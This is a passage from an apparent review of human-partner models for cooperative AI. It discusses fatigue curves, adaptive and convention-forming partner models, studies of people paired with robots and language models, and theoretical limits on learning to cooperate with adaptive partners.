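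In cross-play, Simmons and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained by population-based training, by Fictitious Co-Play, or jointly with a single learning partner. All the test partners were new, except the jointly trained agents' own partners.

| Agent trained with | Score with the same kind of partner | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
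| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The limited partners were the hardest for every agent, and they count toward the last column for every agent except the first. This widens the contrast the paper emphasizes, that only the first agent did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Without the limited partners, the drop for population-based training shrinks from 35 points to about 10, and the drop for Fictitious Co-Play from 48 to about 22. When two agents met the same partners, of kinds that neither had trained with, the first agent did not differ significantly from population-based training or Fictitious Co-Play, though it beat the jointly trained agent by 27.5 points. It scored 20.8 points more than Fictitious Co-Play with limited partners, but it had trained with partners of that kind. So the limits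 neither hurt nor helped the agent much in simulation. Whether they help with people has not been tested yet, but a test with 100 participants is planned.

### Adding fatigue to a proxy

None of these limits changes with time on task. A partner's delays come from the same distributions in its thousandth landing as in its first, so the 45 partners differ from one another but do not simulate fatigue. Very few human proxies do. None of the Overcooked proxies described so far does, and the chess models that use the clock model time pressure rather than fatigue.

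The clearest exception involves sorting images. In the system of Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, an AI classifies some images itself and passes others to a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy rises over the first few images and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_{\text{mid}})}}$$

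$\rho$ counts the images the expert has judged so far, $\rho_{\text{mid}}$ is the count at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its floor, and $k$ sets how steeply accuracy falls. With mid-range settings for a session of 200 images, accuracy is about 90% at its peak, 67.5% after 75 images and 47% after 120. This is far steeper than the 6.9% decline among Schwartzman and colleagues' students, who saw about 310 digits, although judging images may be more tiring. Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the curve from the psychological literature and did not fit it to recorded experts. Their system beat methods that assume an expert's performance is constant, and it also worked with experts whose fatigue patterns it had not trained for. But every simulated expert, in training and testing, followed a version of the same curve.

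An earlier simulation of robot assembly, *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017), models the person's fatigue as a few discrete levels. Each job the person does may move them up a level, and the robot's planner receives a larger penalty for keeping a tired person busy.

A game partner would need only a small addition. Let $x_i(u)$ be partner $i$'s typical delay, or its chance of making an error, after $u$ minutes of play:

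$$x_i(u)=x_i(0)+\Delta_i\big(1-2^{-u/h}\big)$$

$\Delta_i$ is the total change, and $h$ is the time it takes for half of that change to occur, perhaps 15 minutes judging by the vigilance research. If $\Delta_i$ is 40 ms, the delay grows by 15 ms after ten minutes and by 24 ms after 20 minutes, which is little more than one frame of Lunar Lander. A longer tail $\tau$ might matter more than a higher $\mu$, since the students' response times became much more erratic within ten minutes. $\Delta_i$ should be negative for some partners, because some people get faster.

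To fit this formula, researchers would need timed inputs from the same people over at least half an hour of one game, played alone or with an agent that never changes. Schwartzman and colleagues' method, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person, would suit such data. Improvement from practice would hide some of the effect of fatigue. A rest break partway through could help separate the two, since people should recover from fatigue during the break but keep most of what they have learned.

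Minutes may also be the wrong measure. If $u$ counted the work a partner had done, as $\rho$ does for the simulated expert, agents trained with such partners would have a reason to share the work.

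## Proxies that remember the interaction and change with it

A proxy whose fatigue depends only on elapsed time changes in the same way whatever the agent does. A proxy needs some memory of the interaction to imitate people who learn an agent's habits, and few of the proxies described so far have any.

To give human proxies memory, some researchers feed past moves to a cloned model, and others write a rule for when people give up their own plan. Others fit a model of how people's understanding of a robot changes, or learn how a partner's strategy shifts from one round to the next. Reinforcement learning can also produce partners that adapt, but the other approaches start from an idea of what people do.

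### Giving a cloned model a memory

The simplest change is to the clone's input. Alongside the current state, the network receives the last $k$ moves by both players:

$$\sigma_\theta(b_t\mid s_t,h_t),\qquad h_t=(a_{t-k},b_{t-k},\dots,a_{t-1},b_{t-1})$$

Training works as before. The last few moves show which way the person was walking, so the clone no longer has to choose at random at ambiguous spots.

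Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, using a game on an eight-by-eight grid. A person and an AI agent move at the same time and score if they reach matching goals, both stars or both triangles, without colliding. The researchers recorded 190 people playing 30 games each and trained a clone on data from 152 of them. With only the current state as input, the clone predicted 79% of the moves of 19 people it had not trained on, compared with 45% for a model that always takes the shortest path. Adding both players' past moves to the input raised the accuracy, although the paper shows the gain only in a chart.

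Such a gain could occur even if people weren't adapting. People tend to keep moving in the same direction, so their last move helps predict the next. Past moves also help by showing what kind of player someone is. To isolate adaptation, a researcher could test two clones on new people, one given only the person's own past moves and the other also given the agent's. Yu and colleagues added both players' moves at the same time.

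Another of their results suggests that people's play depended little on which AI teammate they played with. The researchers trained separate clones on games with different teammates and tested each clone across all the teammates. Average accuracy ranged from 75.4% to 78.9%, with no significant differences. But the researchers told people which goal to reach in these games, so people had little to learn about the teammate beyond how to avoid bumping into it.

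When people have more to decide, they may follow a different rule with an AI partner than with a human one. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With a human partner, 40% of players used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, which copies the partner's last move, and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With an AI partner, tit-for-tat disappeared and 40% cooperated unconditionally. A clone with memory, trained on pairs of people, would probably have learned to retaliate against an AI that real people kept cooperating with. The 2019 kitchen recordings also come from pairs of people, so a clone trained on them could make the same kind of error.

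A more recent test, *The Convention Gap* (2026), models which card people choose in a cooperative card game with hints, using 155 players with human partners and 228 with AI partners. With AI partners, people were less likely to choose a card the more turns had passed since a hint about it. Adding such timing information improved the model's fit by 0.395 for games left out of the fitting and by 0.383 for people left out. When the model already included other facts about the cards, the gains fell to 0.190 and 0.160. So a memory of recent turns helps predict the choices of new people, but a hint fading over a few turns is very different from getting to know a partner over 20 games.

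Language models can read the whole history of a game, but results from *The Mind*, a card game in which players must time their plays without talking, are discouraging for their use as adaptive proxies. Yang and colleagues put several language models and computer-using agents in the human player's place. People were the only group whose success rate rose consistently over the game with all five partner programs. The AI players mostly became more successful but slower, or faster but less successful.

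### Guessing the agent's goal

Yu and colleagues also built a proxy that uses the agent's past moves for one specific purpose, to work out where the agent is going. They adapted level-k reasoning, an idea from economics in which a level-0 player ignores everyone else and a level-1 player assumes that the others are level-0. Their level-1 person treats the agent as a typical person with a hidden goal $g$, and updates a belief about that goal after every move:

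$$B_t(g)\propto\lambda(g)\prod_{i\le t}\sigma(a_i\mid s_i,g)$$

Here $\lambda(g)$ is the belief before the game starts, and $\sigma(a\mid s,g)$ is the cloned model's probability that someone heading for $g$ would make move $a$. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first, and someone heading for the star steps up with probability 0.6, while someone heading for the triangle does so with probability 0.2. After one step up, the belief in the star is 75%, and after two it is 90%. The simulated person can then head for the matching star.

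When tested on 400 new people who played without being given a goal, this proxy predicted 73.2% of their moves, compared with 61.2% for the same clone heading for a random goal. The improvement is real, but a random goal is a weak comparison because a fixed clone that always headed for the nearer goal might have beaten 61.2%.

A separate experiment tested the belief formula more directly. Two hundred people watched another player's moves and guessed which of two goals that player was heading for. The model's predictions matched 57.6% of their guesses, but 59.4% of the guesses were correct. Assuming that people always guessed correctly would therefore have predicted their guesses slightly better than the model did.

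The best support for the model is indirect. Among the 400 people, those paired with an agent trained with this proxy scored higher than those paired with one trained with the plain clone (p < .0001). In one layout, the first agent moved straight up to signal the star, and 10 of 12 people went to their own star. A self-play agent in the same layout moved down, which left its goal unclear, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. Such a signal works only if people read it. But the proxy's belief starts afresh in every game, so it reads the agent no better in the thirtieth game than in the first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may get better at this with practice.

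### The bounded-memory model

In the bounded-memory adaptation model, the proxy can also abandon its own plan. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed the model in 2016. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied it to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of two bottles. The person has a current plan, or mode, $m$, such as going for the left bottle. From the robot's last $k$ moves, the person judges which mode $r$ the robot is following. If $r$ differs from $m$, the person's next mode $m'$ follows this rule:

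$$P(m'\mid m,r,\alpha)=\begin{cases}\alpha & m'=r\\ 1-\alpha & m'=m\end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability. Someone with $\alpha=0$ never gives way, and someone with $\alpha=1$ always does. In the terms used earlier, the mode is the responsive part of the partner's hidden variable $z$, while $\alpha$ stays constant.

The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, but it can estimate it by disagreeing with the person and watching what happens. Suppose $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.75, the robot clearly heads right, and the person keeps pushing left. A stubborn person would certainly do this, and an adaptable one would do it a quarter of the time, so

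$$P(\alpha=0.75\mid\text{refusal})=\frac{0.5\times0.25}{0.5\times0.25+0.5\times1}=0.2$$

One refusal lowers the chance that the person is adaptable from 50% to 20%, and a second lowers it to 6%. If the person switches instead, $\alpha$ can't be 0. A refusal is weaker evidence when the robot's move is ambiguous. If the person thinks there is only an even chance that the robot is heading right, an adaptable person refuses 62.5% of the time, so one refusal lowers the chance that the person is adaptable from 50% to only 38%.

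In the experiment, the robot received 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. About three steps of disagreement therefore cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage. As a result, the robot insists for a while with people who seem adaptable and gives in to people who don't.

The 51 participants first said which bottle they wanted to clear from the table, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. In one group the robot always went for the better bottle, in another it always followed the person's preference, and in the third it used the model. Everyone did the task three times. Of the 16 people whose robot used the model, 12 steered toward the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. Of the 17 whose robot followed their preference, 15 kept to their first choice every time. People trusted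 the model-based robot more than the one that always went for the better bottle (p = .010), and about as much as the one that always followed their preference.

The difference in trust may have a simpler explanation. The researchers warned two of the groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they did not warn the group whose robot always insisted, even though that robot was the most likely to surprise people.

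Very little of this model comes from human data. Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k$ to 1 because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's previous move. The robot estimates each person's $\alpha$ during the task, choosing among five values from 0 to 1. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed the switching rule and didn't compare its predictions with those of a fixed model. The results show that many people give way to a persistent robot, but they don't show that the rule predicts who will, or when. Three of the 12 people who went along with the robot had returned to their own choice by the last trial. The model doesn't obviously explain this, because nothing in the switching rule makes a person leave a plan that the robot shares.

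Joint tasks provide a more practical reason to account for $\alpha$. When a person and a robot carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarizes experiments on table carrying, on moving around people, and on the joystick task. In each setting, teams did better with a robot that used the model than with one that simply adapted to the person, and trust was similar. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists 69 participants for the table-carrying study.

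The same group also developed a version in which the person responds to the robot's last action in whatever way seems best, and may learn from the outcome that another response is better. A robot that plans with this version may fail on purpose to show the person that a choice is bad. They report that this version captured how people's behavior changed in a table-clearing task.

### A changing picture of the robot

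People in the bounded-memory model switch plans, but their understanding of the robot doesn't improve. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modeled that improvement. Their person has an internal picture of the robot, $\theta_t$, such as how far the arm moves for a given gesture. The picture changes with experience, and the person chooses commands $b_t$ that would work well if it were accurate:

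$$\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_0,s_{0:t+1},b_{0:t}),\qquad P(b_t\mid s_t,\theta_t)\propto e^{Q(s_t,b_t;\theta_t)}$$

$Q$ is the total reward the person would expect after the command $b_t$ if $\theta_t$ were true. Suppose the arm drifts to the left and the person doesn't know it. At first they aim straight at the target and miss. Later they aim to the right of it. A researcher can infer from this shift how their picture of the arm has changed.

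Tian and colleagues modeled $f$ with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, instead of assuming a particular formula. They trained it to make the recorded commands as likely as possible. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed the arm's motion is linear and its costs are quadratic. They also assumed that the person chooses commands without considering what the robot might do.

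No one can observe a real person's $\theta_t$, so the researchers first checked the method on simulated learners. One kind corrected its picture after every error, and another ignored small errors. For both, as the model got better at predicting commands, its estimates of $\theta_t$ got closer to the true values.

For the study with people, the researchers fitted the model to 12 participants who had learned to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. They then used it to teach 10 other people to control two altered versions of the arm, each biased in a different direction. Each person made three attempts of about a minute with each version, and received teaching with only one of them. During teaching, the robot gave equal weight to its own command and the person's, and early on it exaggerated the bias so that people would notice it. People's commands were closer to the ideal with teaching than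 without it (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = .001), but they didn't report feeling any more skilled (p = .689) or understanding the robot any better (p = .299).

So a model fitted to one group was useful for teaching another. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the model's account of learning, because the study didn't test a simple rule for exaggerating the bias, which might have worked just as well. The robot also added its own commands throughout, and the researchers report no test of what people could do afterwards without its help. They also didn't check whether the model predicted new people's commands better than one with an unchanging $\theta$. The model describes a single average learner, and Tian and colleagues warn that some other human bias, such as short-sighted planning, could appear in it as a feature of learning.

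The approach might suit a kitchen proxy well, with $\theta_t$ as the person's current idea of the agent's route. But the linear and quadratic assumptions would not hold there, because putting onions in pots is not a linear task.

### Strategies that shift between rounds

In RILI (robustly influencing latent intent), the partner keeps one strategy $z_i$ throughout round $i$ and may then choose a new one in response to that round, $\tau_i$:

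$$z_{i+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid\tau_i)$$

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) illustrates this with a tower-building task. A robot slides four colored blocks across a table, some closer to the person than others, and the person stacks them. The robot earns points for a particular tower, but the person doesn't know which one. If the person tends to put the nearest block at the bottom, the robot can get its tower by sliding that tower's bottom block closest.

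The robot observes neither $z_i$ nor $f$. In the simulations, one network compresses the last four rounds into 10 numbers, which serve as its prediction of the next strategy. A second network predicts the robot's rewards from those numbers and the robot's own moves. It can do this well only if the 10 numbers capture whatever about the partner affects the score.

The researchers initially trained the robot without human data, using simulated partners that followed four hand-written building rules, such as bottom up and top down. They then tested it with 18 people, each of whom built 35 towers. During the test, the robot kept updating its predictions but chose from movements it had already learned. Over the last five towers, it earned significantly more than a robot using an earlier method, SILI, which assumes that every partner changes strategy by the same rule (F(1,88) = 72.06, p < .001).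 Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis appears to have treated 90 towers by 18 people as independent observations, which would overstate the certainty.

A bigger problem with using this study as evidence about human adaptation is that it mostly tested whether the robot could discover a rule the researchers had assigned. They worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told people to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in, though people didn't follow these instructions exactly. The study measured the robot's rewards rather than how well the model predicted what people did next.

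Mon-Williams, Stouraitis and Vijayakumar (2023), in *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration*, offer a simpler recipe for a changing partner. Their simulated person hits a ball toward one of four places, and the choice depends on a weighted sum:

$$z_t=w_c z_c+w_s z_{s,t}+w_f z_{f,t}$$

The first part is a constant habit, the second depends on the previous episode, and the third depends on the previous action. Drawing new weights creates a new simulated person, and setting $w_s$ and $w_f$ to zero makes the partner fixed again. A kitchen proxy could work the same way. But the researchers chose the structure instead of estimating it from recordings of people, and they tested their agent only with simulated partners.

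### When the response itself changes

RILI allows for partners with different rules, but each rule stays the same unless the partner changes. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) shows why this is a problem. In a driving simulation, an autonomous car used maneuvers meant to slow people down, such as merging in front of them. Its software modeled people as always responding to a given maneuver in the same way. Forty-five people online and 10 in person each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

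The car's tactics worked at first but became less effective. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car more often than at the start (p < .001), and the in-person drivers got further along the road (p < .001). The roundabout was the only place where the online participants showed no significant change, perhaps because they had rarely yielded there to begin with. The in-person drivers had practised without the car until they consistently reached expert scores, so most of their improvement probably came from learning to deal with the car.

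To describe this, Sagheb and colleagues add a second hidden variable, $\phi$, for the rule by which people choose their response:

$$b_t=\pi(s_t,z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=g_s(s_t,a_t,b_t,z_t,\phi_t),\qquad \phi_{t+1}=g_l(s_t,a_t,b_t,\phi_t)$$

Here $z$ might be whether someone is currently driving defensively, and $\phi$ whether being cut off makes them slow down or speed up. Models like RILI keep $\phi$ constant. In one of the researchers' simulations, the driver starts out reacting to the car, becomes assertive if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and backs down again after a crash. The researchers made up these numbers, but one could measure such numbers in repeated encounters with real people.

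In a test of the full method, 20 people each met three versions of the car 60 times. The car that planned for changes in $\phi$ kept slowing people down, while the influence of the car with the static model faded. Adding random noise to the static car's actions did not preserve its influence. In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone, which gave way less often when it used a simplified version of the method.

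These results show that planning for a changing response can help a robot achieve its goal. As with RILI, though, the researchers judged the model by the robot's success, so the model's accuracy in predicting new drivers remains unknown. They had not fitted the long-term rule $g_l$ to recorded drivers beforehand.

The method also depended partly on the robot's behavior being hard to predict. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late so that people couldn't work out its goal. Drivers rated the more influential car as less predictable. This makes sense when the robot's goal is to slow people down and they want to get past. In a shared kitchen it would usually backfire, because a person can't settle into a routine with a cook who keeps changing direction.

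## Conventions that two partners build together

A person can learn an agent's habits without the agent changing, but a convention exists only if both partners follow it. Suppose two cooks who have never met must choose a direction around Coordination Ring. Each picks one at random, keeps it if they match, and picks again if they don't. Each round they have a one-half chance of matching, so about 97% of pairs settle within five rounds. About half of those pairs walk clockwise from then on and half counterclockwise, although every cook follows the same rule.

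Recordings of either cook's earlier games would not reliably predict which direction a pair settles on, because that depends on chance events in the games they play together. Habits from earlier partners can help predict it, since two cooks who have always walked clockwise will probably carry on. But when a clockwise cook meets a counterclockwise one, the result depends on who gives way first, which depends on both of them. A proxy therefore needs a rule for settling on a direction. If it only copied pairs that had already settled, it would learn the two directions but not how to settle on one.

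### Agreeing on names

Some of the best measurements of this process come from repeated reference games, in which one person describes a picture and another tries to pick it out. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analyzed 83 pairs recruited on Mechanical Turk in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*. Both players saw the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. On each trial, the director described one tangram in a text chat and the matcher clicked on a figure. Both then saw whether the choice was right. Each figure was the target once in each of six blocks.

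Descriptions became much shorter. A director might first describe a figure as a person raising their arms like a choir singer and later just say "choir singer", while other pairs called the same figure "ghost" or "angel". Over the game, a director's successive descriptions of a figure became more similar in meaning, while those of different pairs became less similar (p < .001 for both). This is what one would expect of conventions, which are stable within a pair but could have turned out differently.

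The matcher's responses influenced how the director's descriptions changed. In the first block, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4% did in the last. Directors shortened their description of a figure more after a correct choice than after a wrong one (p < .001). The word in the first description that best set a figure apart from the others remained in the last block 24% to 31% of the time, compared with less than 7% for a word picked at random.

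These results don't settle whether the partners create the name together. The same person directed throughout, so each director might have started with a preferred name and dropped the extra words once the matcher seemed to understand. The name would then come from the director alone. Hawkins and colleagues consider this possibility, and the possibility that directors start out unsure and chance determines the name, but they can't distinguish the two with their data.

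### Changing partners

A change of partner gives better evidence. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Everyone played 16 trials with each of the other three members, taking turns as director and naming the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter with each partner, then longer again when the partner changed (p < .001 for both). If people had only become better at describing tangrams, they would have had no reason to return to longer descriptions. The players evidently didn't expect a new partner to understand a name they had settled on with someone else.

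Their past games still counted for something. The opening description became shorter with each new partner (p < .001), and people in the same group came to use similar words even when they weren't currently playing together. To explain both findings, the researchers propose that people keep two layers of expectations. If $\phi_k(u)$ is what partner $k$ takes the word $u$ to mean, then

$$\phi_k(u)\sim\mathrm{Categorical}(\Theta)$$

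where $\Theta$ holds the probabilities of different meanings in the community as a whole. A few trials with one partner reveal a lot about $\phi_k$ and only a little about $\Theta$, but several partners who agree make $\Theta$ more certain. In simulations, a model with one set of meanings for everybody didn't return to longer descriptions at a change of partner. A model that started afresh with each partner didn't learn to open with shorter ones. The two-layer model did both, as people did.

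Practice could also have shortened the opening descriptions, as the researchers acknowledge, but it wouldn't explain why different groups converged on different names. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), a study of 151 pairs, separates practice from convention more directly. People became faster at picking out tangrams in general, but they improved more on those they had repeatedly discussed with their partner than on control tangrams. Pictures aren't essential, since people playing a text-only version also became more successful while using fewer words, according to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025).

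A kitchen proxy could use the same two layers, with one set of expectations about AI agents in general and another about the agent it is playing with. If the proxy reset only the second layer when the agent changed, it would imitate an experienced user meeting a new system.

### Pairing a person with a language model

Being able to form conventions with one kind of partner doesn't guarantee success with another. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of copies of GPT-5 (a 2025 language model from OpenAI), and mixed pairs. Each pair named ten tangrams over 50 rounds, swapping roles every round. People weren't told whether their partner was human. In the table, word overlap is the share of words that a pair's descriptions of the same figure had in common from one block to the next.

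| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Word overlap, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | About twice as high as for two people |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 0.30 |

A researcher who tested GPT-5 with another copy of GPT-5 as the human proxy would have predicted almost perfect accuracy. With real people, GPT-5 still failed about three times in ten after 40 rounds. One reason may be that GPT-5 tended to describe geometry, whereas people preferred analogies. When GPT-5 directed a person, it was also not significantly more likely to reuse words that had worked than words that had failed (p = .307).

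In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies. Mixed pairs then sent messages about as short as those of human pairs, but their accuracy and word overlap were still lower. The researchers conclude that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and newer models may do better.

### Separating the task from the agreement

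Someone who changes partners in a game doesn't have to relearn all of it. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) try to give an agent the same advantage by storing what it knows about the task separately from what it knows about each partner. In each situation of their simplest game, two players press one of four buttons at the same time and score if they pick the same good one. The rules determine the choice when only one button is good, but when two are good, the players need a convention for choosing between them.

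The researchers first tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They gave 23 pairs five tries at three situations, then three new situations. The players couldn't talk but saw each other's choices after every try. In two of the new situations, two buttons were good. Pairs did much better on their first try when these were the same two buttons as in an earlier situation than when the combination was new, so people did carry their conventions over. But everyone kept the same partner for the second task, so the study doesn't show whether they would have dropped the convention with a stranger.

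The agent's network has a task module $g^t$, shared across partners, and a partner module $g_i^p$ for each partner $i$. The task module passes a summary $z$ of the state $s$ to the partner module, and the agent's policy multiplies their outputs:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g_i^p(a\mid z)$$

$Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose buttons 2 and 4 are good, and half the training partners use each. The task module should give each of these buttons a probability of 0.5 and rule out the rest. If the module for one partner then favors button 2 over button 4 by nine to one, the agent presses button 2 with probability 0.9. To encourage this division of labor, training penalizes the difference between the task module's output and the agent's average policy across its $n$ partners:

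$$D(s)=\sum_a\Big|g^t(a\mid s)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big|$$

With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and adds a new partner module. For a new task with familiar partners, it freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module. In the button game, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi, this method generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives.

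Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one state is independent of its choice in another. This fails in a kitchen, where a cook who goes clockwise at one corner will go clockwise at the next. A bigger limitation for adaptive proxies is that the model treats a convention as a fixed rule that the partner already has and the agent must discover. Like CoMeDi's partners, these partners differ from one another but don't adapt to the agent, so the pair never builds a convention together.

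### One wrong move

When the partner responds to the agent, the agent's attempts to learn the convention can affect which conventions remain available. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates this with a repeated game in which the agent has two actions and the partner has three. The table gives the agent's payoff in each round.

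| | Partner plays $b^1$ | Partner plays $b^2$ | Partner plays $b^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays $a^1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays $a^2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

There are two good arrangements, $a^1$ with $b^1$ and $a^2$ with $b^2$, and $b^3$ is a safe choice for the partner. Suppose one possible partner, $\phi_1$, plays $b^1$ until the agent plays $a^2$, then plays $b^3$ forever. Another, $\phi_2$, plays $b^2$ until the agent plays $a^1$, then plays $b^3$ forever. The partner's first move would show the agent which one it has, but both players move at the same time, so the agent must choose its own first move before seeing it.

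If the agent opens with $a^1$ with probability $p$ and then sticks to its choice, its long-run average payoff $V$ is

$$V(\phi_1)=2p+(1-p)=1+p,\qquad V(\phi_2)=p+2(1-p)=2-p$$

A higher $p$ helps with $\phi_1$ but hurts with $\phi_2$, so no strategy can get the full 2 from both. Tossing a fair coin gives the best guarantee, an average of 1.5 with either partner.

To measure such losses, Loftin and Oliehoek define adaptive regret. Let $E$ be a set of strategies the agent might have used instead, such as always playing $a^1$ or always playing $a^2$. The adaptive regret of strategy $\pi$ with partner $\phi$ is

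$$\mathcal R^{\text{adapt}}_E(\pi,\phi)=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)$$

Adaptive regret compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by following the best alternative from the start, allowing for how the partner would have responded. External regret, the more common measure, holds the partner's moves fixed. Suppose an agent always plays $a^2$ with $\phi_1$. After the first round, the partner always plays $b^3$, against which $a^1$ would also have earned 1, so the long-run external regret is zero. The adaptive regret is 1, because always playing $a^1$ would have earned 2 per round.

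*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the paper's payoffs, two players who minimize external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players cooperate and earn 0.6 each.

### Trials that end too soon

Partners that never forgive may seem unrealistic, but forgiving partners can also be hard to learn about. Suppose the partner in the same game uses fictitious play, which means that it counts the agent's past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. After $n$ rounds of $a^1$, the agent tries $a^2$ for $k$ rounds. The partner now expects the following payoffs from its three actions:

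$$b^1:\ \frac{2n}{n+k},\qquad b^2:\ \frac{2k}{n+k},\qquad b^3:\ 1$$

While $k<n$, the partner keeps playing $b^1$ and the agent earns nothing. At $k=n$, all three actions look equally good. The partner clearly prefers $b^2$ only after $n+1$ rounds of $a^2$.

With $n=100$, a trial of 50 rounds would give $a^2$ an average payoff of 0, although its long-run average is 2. If the tied round also earns nothing, the agent needs 2,020 rounds of $a^2$ to bring the average up to 1.9. No fixed trial length is always enough, because the necessary length grows with the time the pair has already spent on the old arrangement. Earlier learning algorithms guarantee good results only if some fixed trial length is enough regardless of the history, or if the necessary length grows slowly. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if it meets the fixed-length condition, which fictitious play does not.

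It does meet a weaker condition, which they call open-ended. For each strategy $e$ in $E$, there must be a long-run average $\mu_e$ that the agent will eventually earn by committing to $e$, whatever history $h$ came before:

$$V(e,\phi\mid h)=\mu_e\quad\text{for every }h$$

An open-ended partner therefore forgives any finite number of mistakes, which rules out $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$.

### The impossibility theorem

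The main theorem says that even this much forgiveness isn't enough. For any $N\ge3$, there is a repeated game with $N$ actions per player in which every learning algorithm does badly with some open-ended partner. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, there is a partner with which the algorithm's adaptive regret is at least

$$\frac12\Big[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\Big]^2$$

In the game used for the proof, both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game goes on forever, and only the long-run average payoff counts. The agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, and $E$ contains the $N$ strategies that always repeat one action. With a very small $\delta$, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as $N$ grows.

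The proof uses a partner designed around the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner reliably matches only the action the agent was least likely to settle on. The agent has probably settled on a different action, so it scores about $1/N$ per round when it could have scored 1.

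If the algorithm never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with its current action and plays at random for that long. The partner would match the action after that, but by then the agent has almost always moved to another. The agent would have earned 1 per round if it had stuck with any single action. For algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes don't, the proof uses whichever of these two partners does more damage. In this case there may be no computer program that can carry out the partner's strategy, so it is still unknown whether some algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

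### Partners that adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally, and describe two versions of this assumption. In the first, a partner uses the simplest of the strategies that it expects to give the highest reward, given its beliefs about the agent. A partner certain that the agent will always play $a^1$ would play $b^1$ every time, because $\phi_1$'s threat adds complexity without increasing its expected reward. A partner that thought $a^1$ and $a^2$ equally likely would have a reason to adapt. The second limits the number of steps in the players' reasoning about each other, much like the level-k proxy of Yu and colleagues. The paper doesn't prove that either assumption makes learning possible.

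Later work shows that rationality alone doesn't ensure cooperation with outsiders. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, consider partners that learn sensibly with anyone and cooperate well with each other. Such a group could still open every game with a secret sequence of moves and follow its usual convention only with partners who knew the sequence. An outsider can't work out the sequence by reasoning about the game.

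Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, therefore let the agent first watch members of the group play each other. The agent imitates them for the first $\tilde T$ rounds, then commits to a strategy that makes continued cooperation worthwhile for a partner that learns. The bound on the number of recorded games it needs grows with $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$. With two actions ($N=2$), that factor is 256 for imitating three rounds but about 4.4 trillion for imitating all of a 20-round game. Committing works because the partner learns to follow, as with always walking clockwise in the earlier example.

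### How much the worst case says about people

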